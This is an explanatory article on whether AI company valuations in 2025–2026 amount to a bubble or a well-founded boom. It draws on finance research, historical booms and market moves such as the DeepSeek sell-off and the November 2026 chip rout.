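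A listed company may prefer cautious forecasts, because investors like results that beat expectations. In July Microsoft forecast revenue of $89.85 billion to $90.95 billion for the next quarter and growth of about 45% at Azure. Microsoft then reported revenue of $92.3 billion and Azure growth of 48%. One quarter is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that every company's forecast is too high.

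Banks have a different conflict of interest. Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs are leading Meta's share sale, and both publish research on AI and the stock market. A bank whose analysts criticise a company may lose the chance to earn fees from it.

Research on earlier listings found that such conflicts affect analysts' advice. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) studied American companies that went public in the early 1990s. Shares did worse after a "buy" recommendation from the bank that had managed the listing than after one from an unconnected bank, and investors did not fully allow for the bias.

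In 2003, large American banks reached a settlement with regulators that separated research from investment banking. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, found that analysts whose banks had investment banking ties to a company were afterwards no more likely than other analysts to issue optimistic recommendations, but were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ones. If these findings hold for AI companies, a lack of "sell" recommendations from analysts at a company's own banks is weak evidence about its prospects.

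Connected analysts can still ask difficult questions. In January a Morgan Stanley analyst told Microsoft's executives that investors were worried about the return on its capital expenditure. An analyst at another bank asked whether OpenAI could keep its promises, and Hood first pointed to the 55% of the backlog that came from other customers.

### Would customers buy this much without the finance?

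Suppliers mostly argue that they are building because customers want more computing power than they can provide. Microsoft reported in both January and July that demand exceeded supply. The neocloud CoreWeave told investors in November that it was largely sold out through 2027, and rental prices for two older generations of Nvidia chips had risen by 30% to 50% in a quarter. Thoelcke reports that Oracle was using 97.9% of its AI chips and renewed expiring contracts at prices 20% higher. If companies were building data centres only because money was cheap, many of these chips should be idle.

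However, chip rents can be high because customers are spending investors' money. A lab that has just raised $50 billion can bid up rents whether or not its own customers will ever repay the investment. The amount of demand from businesses that pay out of their own revenue is therefore a more informative measure.

Microsoft's accounts allow a rough estimate of OpenAI's contribution to Azure's growth. Azure's revenue was $33.2 billion between July and September 2026, about $10.8 billion more than a year earlier. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft averaged $6 billion a quarter in the previous fiscal year and were presumably lower at its start, so they probably rose by at least $4 billion over the same period. If all of that increase went to Azure, OpenAI accounted for more than a third of Azure's growth. The share may be smaller, because the payments also include part of OpenAI's own revenue. Other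 customers probably provided much of the growth, although some of them are start-ups that also spend investors' money.

The autumn of 2026 was a limited test of the two explanations. In November, after borrowing had become more expensive for neoclouds, CoreWeave reported rising chip prices and a full order book. This supports the view that demand is strong in its own right. But the largest labs could still raise money, and Anthropic raised a record amount that month. It would be a much stronger test if the labs had to cover their spending with revenue from customers. If rental prices held up then, it would mean that other businesses wanted the chips enough to take over the labs' share. If prices collapsed, it would mean that investors had been funding much of the demand that they took as evidence for their forecasts.

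## How can a bubble be told from a well-founded boom?

A bubble exists when prices are higher than any reasonable forecast of future cash can support, and buyers pay them because they hope to resell. A high price alone does not prove there is a bubble, because the profits may still arrive. There can also be a bubble while AI revenue is rising, since some of that revenue comes from customers who are spending investors' money. The main difficulty is agreeing on which forecasts are reasonable. Wang and Chen cite the economist Eugene Fama, who argued that anyone who calls a price wrong relies on a model of the right price, and that the model may be wrong instead.

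### Why uncertainty can raise a price

A company can be worth more when investors are less sure how well it will do, as Pástor and Veronesi argue in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*. Suppose a company will pay a dividend of $1 next year and investors require a return of 6%. With the steady-growth formula that underlies P/E ratios, the price is:

Growth of 2% for certain: 1 / (0.06 − 0.02) = $25
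Even chance of 0% or 4%: ½ × 1 / 0.06 + ½ × 1 / (0.06 − 0.04) = $33

Average growth is 2% in both cases. But because growth compounds, growing at 4% instead of 2% adds $25 to the price, while not growing at all takes away only $8.

Now suppose investors learn that the company will not grow. The price falls from $33 to $17, and many people will say that a bubble has burst, although $33 was a fair price given what anyone knew at the time. Even if growth turns out to be 2%, the average, the price falls to $25. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI and concludes that price-to-earnings and similar ratios should fall as the technology's economic importance becomes clearer.

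Pástor and Veronesi calculated how much investor uncertainty would justify the Nasdaq's peak prices in 2000, and judged that amount "high but plausible". They also found that uncertainty raises prices most when investors require little extra return for owning shares. In the example, uncertainty raises the price by a third at a required return of 6%, and by 80% at 5%.

The argument can justify almost any price. If the possible growth rates are −1% and 5%, the average is still 2%, but the shares are worth $57. Nobody can directly observe how uncertain investors are, so it is hard to show that they weren't uncertain enough to justify a price. The example also assumes that the growth rates differ for ever. If they differ for only ten years and then both become 2%, the price is barely above $25. Ten years of uncertainty has a large effect on the price only if the possible growth rates are much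 further apart, as they plausibly are for a young AI company.

### Can prices fall because a technology succeeds?

Pástor and Veronesi's *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* describes a second way for prices to rise and fall without irrational investors. Most investors own shares in many companies. While a new technology is small, its failure would cost them little, so they accept a modest return for the risk. Once the whole economy depends on it, a disappointment would hurt jobs and nearly all shares at once, so investors want a higher return, which pushes prices down.

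A company that will pay investors $1 next year, with payments growing 4% a year, is worth $50 if investors require a 6% return. Good news then raises expected growth to 4.5%, but it also leads investors to expect the technology to spread everywhere, so they require a 7% return. The price falls to 1 / (0.07 − 0.045) = $40.

Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, doubt that this happens in practice. They re-ran the original model and found that the fall in prices depends on the artificial assumption that the economy decides on one preset date whether to adopt the technology. Just before that date, a little good news can turn probable rejection into probable adoption, so the shared risk suddenly jumps. If firms can adopt the technology whenever it is worthwhile, the risk builds up gradually, and under the model's standard assumptions share prices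 keep rising. Only the ratio of price to book value (roughly, the money invested in the company) still rises and then falls.

The theory also predicts that prices should fall while profits are still improving, which outsiders can check. Contrary to this prediction, Gutierrez and Ready found that dot-com companies' profitability dropped along with their share prices. From October 2022 to December 2025, the prices and profitability of AI companies rose together.

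Events since then fit the theory slightly better. Most of the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) peaked around the start of June 2026 and had fallen by mid-July, according to UnHerd (2026). Alphabet's shares also dropped in October despite strong growth in its cloud business, but that may be because its heavy spending led investors to expect less cash.

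### Too many winners in one market

A group of companies can be overpriced even when each price looks reasonable. *The Big Market Delusion* (Cornell and Damodaran, 2020) attributes this to overconfidence. A huge new market attracts founders who are too sure they will win it and venture investors who are too sure they can pick the winners. Both groups value a company by the size of the market and give too little thought to its competitors.

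Suppose AI developers together have $1 trillion in revenue in 2036. A reverse discounted cash flow (DCF) analysis gives the revenue that each of five companies needs to justify its price.

| Company | Revenue needed, $ billion | Implied market share |
|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 40% |
| B | 350 | 35% |
| C | 250 | 25% |
| D | 200 | 20% |
| E | 150 | 15% |
| Total | 1,350 | 135% |

An investor could make a decent case for any one of these companies, but investors who own all five have paid for 35% more revenue than the market will contain. Uncertainty about who will win doesn't explain the excess, because each revenue figure is already an average over good and bad outcomes, and the companies' average revenues can't add up to more than the average size of the market.

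However, that average may be larger than the most likely size. If the market is equally likely to reach $2 trillion or $700 billion, the average is $1.35 trillion and the five prices are consistent. A sceptic therefore has to show that the prices require too much revenue even after allowing for a small chance of an enormous market.

In August 2015, Damodaran applied this test to online advertising, as he describes in *The Market is Huge! Revisiting the Big Market Delusion* (2019). The listed companies needed $523 billion of revenue in 2025 to justify their prices, while an optimistic forecast put the whole market at $466 billion. Prices did not crash. By 2019 some of the companies had failed or merged and others had grown enough to justify their prices, which Damodaran called a correction in slow motion. Facebook alone needed about $129 billion in 2025. Meta, as the company is now called,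 reported more than that for 2023, so the test was too pessimistic for the most successful company.

Cannabis shares fell much faster. In October 2018 the ten largest companies were worth $48 billion, more than 20 times their combined revenue. Within about a year, cannabis shares lost more than half their value, though Damodaran saw no significant change in the underlying businesses. He listed AI among the big markets in December 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared. The argument helps to identify markets that attract overconfident investors, but is little help in predicting when prices will fall.

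### How often do steep rises end in crashes?

Accounts of past bubbles mostly leave out industries whose shares soared and never crashed. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) includes them. It identifies 40 cases between 1928 and 2012 in which an American industry's shares returned at least 100% in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. It counts a fall of 40% or more within the next two years as a crash.

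| Outcome | Cases | Average return after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 21 | −5% | −42% |
| No crash | 19 | 21% | 46% |
| All | 40 | 7% | 0% |

The chance of a crash after a run-up was about 53%. Advisor Perspectives (2017) reports a 14% chance for a randomly chosen two-year period. The chance of a crash rose with the size of the run-up, from 20% for industries that had beaten the market by 50 percentage points to 80% for those that had beaten it by 150. But the average return over the next two years was no worse than the market's, because gains in the industries that kept rising offset the losses in those that crashed.

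Betting against these industries was also risky. Even when a crash followed, prices rose another 30% on average before peaking. Software shares doubled in the two years to August 1978 and then more than doubled again in the next two.

The 40 cases provide less evidence than 40 independent cases would, since four of them belong to the dot-com boom. The result was similar in other countries, where crashes followed 53 of 107 run-ups, though many of those run-ups also happened at the same time.

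Booms were more likely to end in a crash when prices had become more volatile and had risen at an accelerating rate, companies had sold more new shares, and the newest companies' shares had risen most. In the American data, sales growth did not help predict which industries would crash. This weakens the argument that AI companies' fast growth is a reason not to worry.

The record applies only loosely to AI. The Nasdaq index nearly doubled between October 2022 and early 2025, according to *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). That is too slow to qualify, but narrower groups such as chipmakers may have risen fast enough. The very large share sales by Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta in 2026 fit one of the warning signs. Even a crash would not prove that there had been a bubble, because investors in Pástor and Veronesi's model lose half their money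 on bad news without one.

### Tests for explosive prices

Overpricing that rests only on resale has to keep growing, because it never pays its owners any cash. Suppose they require 10% a year and see a 20% chance each year that the overpricing will vanish. It must then grow by 37.5% in every year that it survives, since 0.8 × 1.375 = 1.1. It makes up more and more of the price, which therefore rises faster and faster. Economists look for this acceleration by estimating b in

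change in price this month = a + b × last month's price + random noise

where prices are in logarithms. If b is zero, past prices do not help to predict the next change. If b is positive, the price rises faster the higher it gets, and economists call it explosive. The most common version of the test repeats the estimate for many start and end dates, so it can also date the explosive periods.

*Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom* (Basele, Phillips and Shi, 2025) found bubbles in the Nasdaq and in all of the Magnificent Seven except Apple between December 2022 and January 2025. A follow-up, *From Innovation to Speculation* (Basele, Phillips and Shi, 2026), still found clear signs of exuberance in most of these shares, especially a few such as Nvidia.

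But a sound boom can look the same as a bubble. Chen and colleagues simulated a new technology that raises dividend growth for some years before its effect fades. Investors in the simulation price the shares correctly, yet prices accelerate as the years of fast growth come closer. The test should give a false alarm in 5% of such simulations, but it gave one in 93% when applied to share prices with their trend removed, and in all of them when applied to the ratio of prices to dividends.

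Chen and colleagues then tried to remove the effect of technology from real prices. They estimated how the Nasdaq had moved with productivity, patents and investment in information technology between 2006 and 2019, and used this to predict the index from 2020 to 2025. They found no explosive growth in the gap between the actual and predicted values. A similar calculation for the dot-com boom found explosive growth from December 1999 to March 2000, but the evidence was weak and disappeared when they estimated the relationship from other years. Among the Magnificent Seven, only Tesla and Apple showed explosive prices after the adjustment.

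This adjustment could easily hide a bubble in AI. The estimates link 10% more investment in information technology to a Nasdaq about 23% higher. If enthusiastic investors finance too many data centres, the calculation counts the excess building as a reason for higher share prices. The calculation also implies that the Nasdaq was on average about 17% too low between 2020 and 2025, which few sceptics would accept. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that finding no explosive growth does not rule out speculation.

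The choice of data matters too. The ordinary test, run without adjustment on the Nasdaq from 1975 to 2025, detected an explosive period around the dot-com peak but none during the AI boom. This conflicts with Basele and colleagues' results for the same index.

### Different answers for different parts of the industry

Some AI companies may be overpriced while others are not. Wang and Chen compared evidence on prices, revenue, spending and adoption for each part of the industry as of May 2026.

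| Part of the industry | Support for high prices | How investors could be overpaying |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Large sales and high margins already exist | Customers may order twice during a shortage and cancel later |
| Cloud platforms | Established customers and strong finances | New capacity may protect market share but earn a poor return |
| Data centres and power | Suitable sites and grid connections are scarce | Loans may last longer than the equipment stays useful |
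| AI labs | Revenue is growing fast | Computing costs and cheaper rival models may consume the profit |
| Applications | Some products become part of customers' daily work | Customers can easily switch to a similar product |

Wang and Chen called AI a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They saw the strongest signs of a bubble in highly valued private labs, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects. The valuations of the large listed suppliers had better support, because those companies had real revenue and margins.

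These are judgements rather than measurements. Wang and Chen recommend tests for explosive prices but ran none, and they had no audited accounts for the private labs. The parts of the industry also depend on each other, since some of the sales that support chipmakers' share prices depend on the labs' ability to raise money.

### Railways and fibre-optic cables

Railways and the internet changed the world, but investors in both lost fortunes because they misjudged how much demand there would be or when it would come. The financial historian Edward Chancellor compares these booms with AI in the second part of *Valuing AI* (Grantham, 2026), an essay published by the fund manager GMO.

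British railway investment peaked at about 7% of national income in the 1840s. Someone at the time worked out that the 8,000 miles of newly approved lines could earn their expected 10% return only if the industry's revenue and passenger numbers rose at least fivefold in five years, or about 38% a year. Investors had this calculation but went ahead. Competing companies built three lines between London and Peterborough, and railway shares fell by more than 65% in the second half of the decade.

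In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies justified laying huge amounts of fibre-optic cable by claiming that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko and a colleague at AT&T Labs found at the time that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, doubling every hundred days produces a 2,000-fold increase, and doubling every year an eightfold one. Traffic did grow very fast, but much of the cable lay unused for years and many of its owners went bankrupt.

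Being early may be even more costly in AI, because chips go out of date sooner than cables or railways. Suppose a cable costs $100 million and earns $12 million a year for 20 years. At a discount rate of 8%, those earnings are worth $118 million. If customers arrive five years late, the remaining earnings are worth $70 million, so the owner loses 30% of the investment. With chips that last only five years, the same delay would cost the owner the whole investment, because the chips would be out of date before any customers arrived.

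AI spending is smaller relative to the economy than railway spending was. Chancellor puts the hyperscalers' capital expenditure at 1.3% of American GDP in 2025. Since the five largest spenders expected to roughly double their spending in 2026, the share may have reached about 2.5%. AI companies are also using most of their capacity, whereas the telecommunications companies were not. But high use today doesn't show that there will be enough demand for the data centres due to open in 2028.

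### Three investment firms, three readings

In January 2026, GMO, the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and the fund manager AQR each published a view of the market. The views of Andreessen Horowitz and AQR are cited here from Dubach's summary in *Buying the Haystack Might Not Work This Year* (2026).

GMO sees a bubble and expects most investors to suffer very large losses. It defines a bubble as a price two standard deviations above its long-term trend after inflation, and Jeremy Grantham, its co-founder, writes that such bubbles in large developed stock markets had always ended with prices back at the trend. American shares cost about 40 times their average inflation-adjusted profit over the past ten years (a measure called CAPE), compared with a long-run average of 17.6. In January 2000, GMO correctly forecast that American shares would lose value over the next decade, though it predicted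 a loss of 1.9% a year after inflation and the actual loss was 3.5%. But its rule has not worked since December 2021. Prices fell in 2022 but recovered before falling to the trend, and Grantham attributes the recovery to ChatGPT. GMO has long favoured cheap shares over popular ones, so it stands to gain clients when investors fear a bubble, and its essay advertises a book by Grantham.

Andreessen Horowitz thinks demand justifies the prices. It reports that customers were using 80% of AI chip capacity, compared with 7% of fibre-optic capacity in the dot-com years, and that the 50 largest private AI companies together had annual revenue of $40.6 billion. It attributes the rise in share prices to growing profits. Technology shares traded at 30 to 35 times earnings, less than half the level of 2000. The firm invests in AI start-ups, and optimism about AI helps it raise money and supports the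 valuations of its holdings.

AQR forecasts returns rather than making a claim about AI. It expects shares in large American companies to return 3.9% a year after inflation over the next five to ten years, compared with about 5% for shares in other developed countries. It sees an even chance that actual share returns will differ from its estimates by more than three percentage points a year. AQR sells strategies that benefit when investors move money out of American technology shares.

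AQR and Andreessen Horowitz could both be right. If a company's profits grow by 10% a year for a decade while its valuation falls from 35 times earnings to 20, its shares gain only 4% a year. Investors can therefore earn a mediocre return on a very successful company without there having been a bubble.

GMO's disagreement with Andreessen Horowitz is harder to resolve because it concerns the profits themselves. Fortune (2026) reported an argument that the bubble may be in companies' earnings rather than in the multiples investors pay for them. For example, a share that costs $100 and earns $4 looks reasonable at 25 times earnings. But if half of those earnings come from a temporary shortage, the share costs 50 times its normal earnings.

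Accounting rules can inflate profits during a building boom, as the strategist Gerard Minack points out in Chancellor's essay. Suppose a chipmaker sells chips for $100 billion that cost $40 billion to make. It reports a $60 billion profit at once, while the buyer spreads the $100 billion over five years and reports an expense of only $20 billion in the first. Their combined profit rises by $40 billion that year, even if the buyer has not yet earned anything from the chips. If it never does, the two companies will have lost $40 billion between them by the end of the fifth year.

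### Which observations would settle it?

AI shares could fall in either a bubble or a well-founded boom, and the number of people using AI could keep growing in either, so neither development would be enough to distinguish them.

| What to observe | Expected in a well-founded boom | Expected in a bubble |
|---|---|---|
| Profits after data-centre building slows | Chipmakers earn less, but companies that sell AI services earn more | Both earn less |
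| What chips bought in 2024 earn over their lifetime | Enough from final customers to cover their cost and a normal return | Much less, even though customers used the chips heavily |
| Revenue that the prices of all competitors require | No more than the average forecast for the whole market | More than even optimistic forecasts allow |
| What buyers themselves expect the companies to earn | Enough to justify the price | Too little, but buyers expect to resell at a profit |

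The results for chips bought in 2024 won't be known until about 2029, but researchers could ask buyers now what they expect. They could also ask investors what they would pay for a share they had to keep for ten years. Almost everyone would offer less than the market price, because people value being able to sell. If the discount were much larger for AI companies than for others with similar risks, it would suggest that part of the AI companies' share price depends on hopes of resale.

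Greenwood and colleagues recommend looking for identical assets that sell at different prices, because this requires no forecast. Suppose an investment fund owns $100 million of AI shares and nothing else, but the fund's own shares trade for a total of $180 million. Its buyers are paying $1.80 for each dollar of AI shares. They may be paying for access they could not get elsewhere if the fund owns stakes in private companies, but if it owns only listed shares, they could buy the same shares for $1 on the stock exchange.

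## What makes investors revise their view of AI, and do they revise it enough?

Nobody will know for years whether the chips bought in 2024 earned back their cost, so investors revise their views on weaker evidence, such as a quarterly report, a competitor's new model or an election. A share price moves when such news changes the cash investors expect from the company or the discount rate they apply to it.

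Take a company that will pay its owners $1 next year, with payments growing by 5% a year. If investors require a 9% return, the shares are worth $25. Any one of these changes would lower the price by about 11%:

| What changes | New price |
|---|---|
| The required return rises from 9% to 9.5% | $22.20 |
| Expected long-run growth falls from 5% to 4.5% | $22.20 |
| Investors expect 11% less cash in every future year | $22.30 |
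| The company pays nothing for three years, then returns to its old path | $22.40 |

Outsiders can't directly see why a share price fell, but research on past returns offers some clues. In *A Variance Decomposition for Stock Returns*, Campbell (1991) found that changes in required returns mattered about as much as changes in expected dividends for the American market as a whole. In *What Drives Firm-Level Stock Returns?*, Vuolteenaho (2002) found that news about cash flows matters most for individual companies. If one AI company's shares fall alone, investors have probably lowered their forecast of its profits. If nearly all shares fall, investors may also want a higher return for bearing risk.

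Only surprises move prices, because the price already includes what investors expect. Suppose a new law would cut a company's value from $100 to $90, and investors see a 70% chance that it will pass. The shares trade at $93. They fall by about 3% if the law passes and rise by 7.5% if it fails. A small reaction therefore doesn't mean the news was unimportant, and shares can fall on good results if investors had hoped for better ones.

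### DeepSeek and the need for chips

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best on many reasoning tests and that anyone could download. DeepSeek had reported a month earlier that the final training run of the model R1 was built on used only about $5.6 million worth of chip time, not counting earlier research and experiments. Chip shares reacted little for a week. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value, at the time the largest one-day loss by any company.

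Investors had come to doubt that better AI would always need many more chips. If better methods cut the chips needed per task by 90%, chip sales fall unless people use AI for at least ten times as many tasks. Optimists expected use to grow by at least that much. They cited the 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

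The optimists were right about the next two years. Nvidia's shares regained about 9% on 28 January, fell again that spring in a wider slump over tariffs, and reached a new record in June. The five largest spenders raised their capital expenditure by 69% in 2025. Investors who sold on 27 January because they expected spending to fall were wrong, although their fear was not unreasonable given what anyone knew at the time.

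The delay is harder to explain, since the model and the cost estimate were public a week before the fall. Many investors probably noticed them only when DeepSeek's app became popular and newspapers wrote about it.

### When investors feared that AI would succeed

In February 2026 the shares of software companies fell because tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code had become good enough that investors wondered whether customers would still pay for specialised software. *Trillion-dollar AI market wipeout* (Pringle, 2026) cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that software companies lost some $2 trillion in value. Their shares fell to a third below their recent peak, and IBM's fell 13% on 23 February alone, according to the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*. One trigger was an essay by Citrini Research, presented as a scenario rather than a forecast, that described how AI could destroy the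 business of many established companies.

Investors had changed their minds about who would keep the profit from AI, without becoming more pessimistic about what it could do. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank told clients that as recently as October 2025, prices had implied that "almost every tech company would come out a winner". The S&P 500 was almost exactly where it had ended 2025, so investors had mostly moved money from some companies to others.

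A small doubt about the distant future is enough to justify a fall of a third in the shares of companies whose profits had hardly changed. Suppose investors in the $25 company come to see a 2% chance each year that AI will wipe out its business. The shares are then worth about $16, or 36% less. The company would still have an 82% chance of surviving the next ten years. Its next few quarterly reports would probably look the same as before, so neither the investors who sold nor those who stayed could easily prove the others wrong.

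Experts offered little guidance. The Kent Clark Center, which regularly surveys economists, asked finance professors whether an AI-driven productivity boom in services would substantially reduce the valuations of companies with many white-collar employees. After weighting by the professors' confidence, 61% were uncertain, 29% disagreed and 10% agreed. The economist Anil Kashyap objected that Citrini's scenario needed large organisations to react much faster than they plausibly could. Reid also thought the falls outside the technology industry looked overdone, but he expected that even the end of 2026 would be too early to identify the long-term winners.

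The same fear later spread to Alphabet, a much larger company. After its results in October, the technology analyst Dan Ives wrote that the argument that AI would crush internet search had become credible for the first time (Kitson, 2026, *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending*).

### Safety warnings and the price of a slowdown

In September 2026 the heads of leading AI labs warned that development had to slow down to prevent threats to humanity. Shares linked to AI fell sharply in Asia on 14 September, according to Rappler's *AI-linked Asian stocks slump after top lab CEOs call for slowing down* (2026). The Nasdaq lost 1% the same day, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*. A week later, Lim's *AI safety warnings rattle tech stocks* (2026) still attributed falls in American and Singaporean technology shares to such warnings.

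*Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell by more than 3%, while those of Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. If investors had mainly raised their estimate of the chance of extinction, all four should have fallen, because none of the companies would earn anything afterwards. The pattern fits a belief that companies would buy fewer chips, since a slowdown would reduce a chipmaker's sales but immediately save hyperscalers money.

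A slowdown that applied to everyone could even help the hyperscalers, because each could then spend less without losing customers to the others.

The fall did not last, and the Nasdaq closed at a record on 6 October, just over three weeks after the warnings. Investors may have decided that no slowdown was coming, or good news about profits may have outweighed the risk. Yet at two conferences in Singapore the next day, existential and financial risks from AI were among investors' main concerns, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Existential threats join bubble fears as AI mood sobers at Singapore forums* (2026).

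### Alphabet's fall despite 25% growth

Alphabet reported on 28 October that its revenue had grown by 25%. The next day its shares fell by about 12%, their worst day since the company listed in 2004, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks crushed as Nasdaq tumbles more than 600 points*. At the lowest point, Alphabet had lost about $500 billion in value, Subhani reports, roughly 55 times the quarter's negative free cash flow of $9 billion. One bad quarter can't account for a loss that large, so investors must also have revised their forecasts for many later years or the return they required.

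Alphabet's revenue grew but fell short of forecasts, which probably surprised investors more than the size of its spending. Ives told clients that spending by Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet was broadly in line with expectations and that their cloud results were strong. Christopher Low of FHN Financial told the news agency AFP that search advertising had weakened, perhaps partly because AI-assisted search was better at avoiding ads, and that Alphabet's returns on its AI investments were "not very good". Search advertising earns much of the money that pays for Alphabet's data centres, so doubts about advertising and about AI returns reinforce each other.

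Investors also seem to have drawn conclusions about AI from results that had other causes. Intel's shares fell by nearly 29% at the opening on 30 October after it forecast weak sales, which it blamed on the PC market and manufacturing bottlenecks. Its customers were paying more for memory because AI data centres were using so much of it, which was, if anything, evidence of strong demand for AI hardware. Yet Low said investors were reading company-specific problems as signs that the whole sector would slow.

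### The sell-off after the American elections

On 3 November the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, and voters approved most of 41 local measures to restrict data centres. *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the Dow Jones index rose by 3% the following day, its best response to a midterm election in 44 years. Among companies that depend on data centres, the power company Vistra fell 14% and the equipment supplier Vertiv fell 13%, but Nvidia fell only 3%.

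Chip shares fell sharply a day later, on 5 November. The PHLX Semiconductor Index, the main index of US-listed chip companies, fell 12.25% to 9,011.14, its largest one-day fall since March 2020, according to International Business Times' *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout* (2026). A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026), confirms the 12% fall.

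| 5 November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| Chip designer AMD | −17% |
| PHLX Semiconductor Index | −12% |
| Neocloud CoreWeave | −10% |
| Nvidia | −9% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −6.4% |
| S&P 500 | −4.4% |
| Microsoft | −3.6% |
| Alphabet and Amazon | −2.2% each |

The S&P 500 figure comes from KIRO 7's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). As in September, chip sellers lost much more than chip buyers.

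Analysts mostly attributed the fall to the risk that state and local politicians would block new data centres. The bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten around 30% of the capacity that the United States was expected to add in 2028. This alone would justify only a small fall. If the $25 company lost 30% of its 2028 profit and never made it up, but nothing else changed, its shares would be worth about 1% less. The loss would matter more to a chipmaker whose profits investors expect to shrink after the boom, but hardly enough to explain a 12% fall. Investors must also have expected restrictions to last for years, worried that AI companies would run short of money, or wanted to sell before others did.

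Bond investors revised their views too. A credit default swap is insurance against a borrower's failure to pay, and the price of five-year cover on CoreWeave's debt rose to a record 12.7% of the insured amount per year. If lenders would recover 40% of their money in a default, that price corresponds to a 21% chance of default each year. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers charge extra for taking the risk.

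Investors knew most of the election results throughout 4 November, so the delay suggests prices reacted slowly. But fresh news also arrived on 5 November. Asian shares had fallen overnight, and the chip companies Qualcomm and Arm each lost about 11% after weak technology earnings. Hedge funds had already been selling chip and neocloud shares for weeks, according to an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026).

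Chip stocks showed no clear direction over the following month. The chip index closed at 9,626.80 on 2 December, still 35.9% higher than at the start of the year (EconoTimes, 2026, *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop*). It then rose above 10,000, close to its level before the sell-off, but fell by 6.4% the next day (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*).

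### What fund managers said a week later

Bank of America surveyed global fund managers between 6 and 12 November, just after the sell-off. The 169 respondents managed $461 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Cut Technology Overweight to 12% Amid AI Spending Concerns* (2026). Their net overweight in technology fell from 37% to 12%, the steepest monthly drop since June 2006.

The net overweight is the percentage of managers who hold more technology than their benchmark minus the percentage who hold less. It would fall from 37% to 12% if, for example, the first group shrank from 50% to 40% and the second grew from 13% to 28%. Because it counts managers rather than money, a 25-point fall doesn't mean they sold a quarter of their technology shares.

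In the same survey, 52% of respondents expected at least one AI hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. Only 16% wanted companies to invest more, the lowest percentage since May 2020, according to HedgeCo's *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026). Another question asked where a credit crisis was most likely to begin, and 38% chose the bonds of AI hyperscalers.

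These managers had not prepared for a crash. On balance they still held more technology than their benchmarks, only 3% predicted a recession, and they kept just 3.6% of their assets in cash. Many seem to have expected AI spending to fall without doing much harm. That view makes more sense for owners of hyperscalers, which would save money, than for owners of chipmakers. Yet the managers named buying chip shares as the most crowded trade.

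The survey followed the sell-off, so it can't show whether managers sold because their beliefs had changed or became gloomier because prices had fallen. The same doubt applies to expert forecasts. According to the Ifeng article, SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of worldwide spending on AI chips on 13 November, by 19% for 2027 and 40% for 2030. It still expected spending to rise about 24% a year, from $392 billion in 2026 to $923 billion in 2030. Its earlier forecast implied growth of about 41% a year from the same starting point.

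### Why Anthropic's shares rose while the market fell

On 19 November 2026 the S&P 500 fell 2%, its sixth loss in a row, and ended the day 8.2% below its October record, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026). Stan reports that Anthropic's shares finished their first day of trading 17% above their listing price. Investors may seem to have lost faith in AI in general but gained faith in Anthropic.

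The fall in the index, however, compares two market prices a day apart, while Anthropic's gain compares a market price with the price that the company and its bankers chose. Bankers usually set that price low enough to leave buyers a profit. American listings since 1980 have risen by an average of about 19% on their first day, according to Jay Ritter's statistics. By that standard, Anthropic's 17% gain is ordinary and is weak evidence that anyone revised their view of the company that day.

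The change after trading opened is a fairer comparison. Anthropic's shares fell 13% between the first trade and the close, much more than the indexes fell that day. But strong demand for the shares in a nervous market suggests that investors were distinguishing between AI companies rather than abandoning them all.

### How to test whether forecasters revise enough

Economists can test revisions without knowing what the right forecast was when the news arrived. They compare each revision with the error that remains afterwards:

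actual result − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast) + random noise

If forecasters use news well, their revisions should not predict their remaining errors, and b should be zero. A positive b means that results tend to land beyond the revised forecast in the direction of the revision, so forecasters revised too little, while a negative b means they revised too much.

Suppose three analysts forecast a chipmaker's sales at $100 billion. All of them receive good news, and sales turn out to be $120 billion.

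| Analyst's reaction | New forecast | Revision | Remaining error | Error / revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak | $110 billion | +10 | +10 | +1.0 |
| Right | $120 billion | +20 | 0 | 0 |
| Too strong | $130 billion | +30 | −10 | −0.33 |

A single case could be luck, so researchers estimate b from many forecasts. *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (Coibion and Gorodnichenko, 2015) popularized this test and found that b was about 1.2 for the average inflation forecast of American professional forecasters. The average forecast had therefore moved a little less than half as far as it should have.

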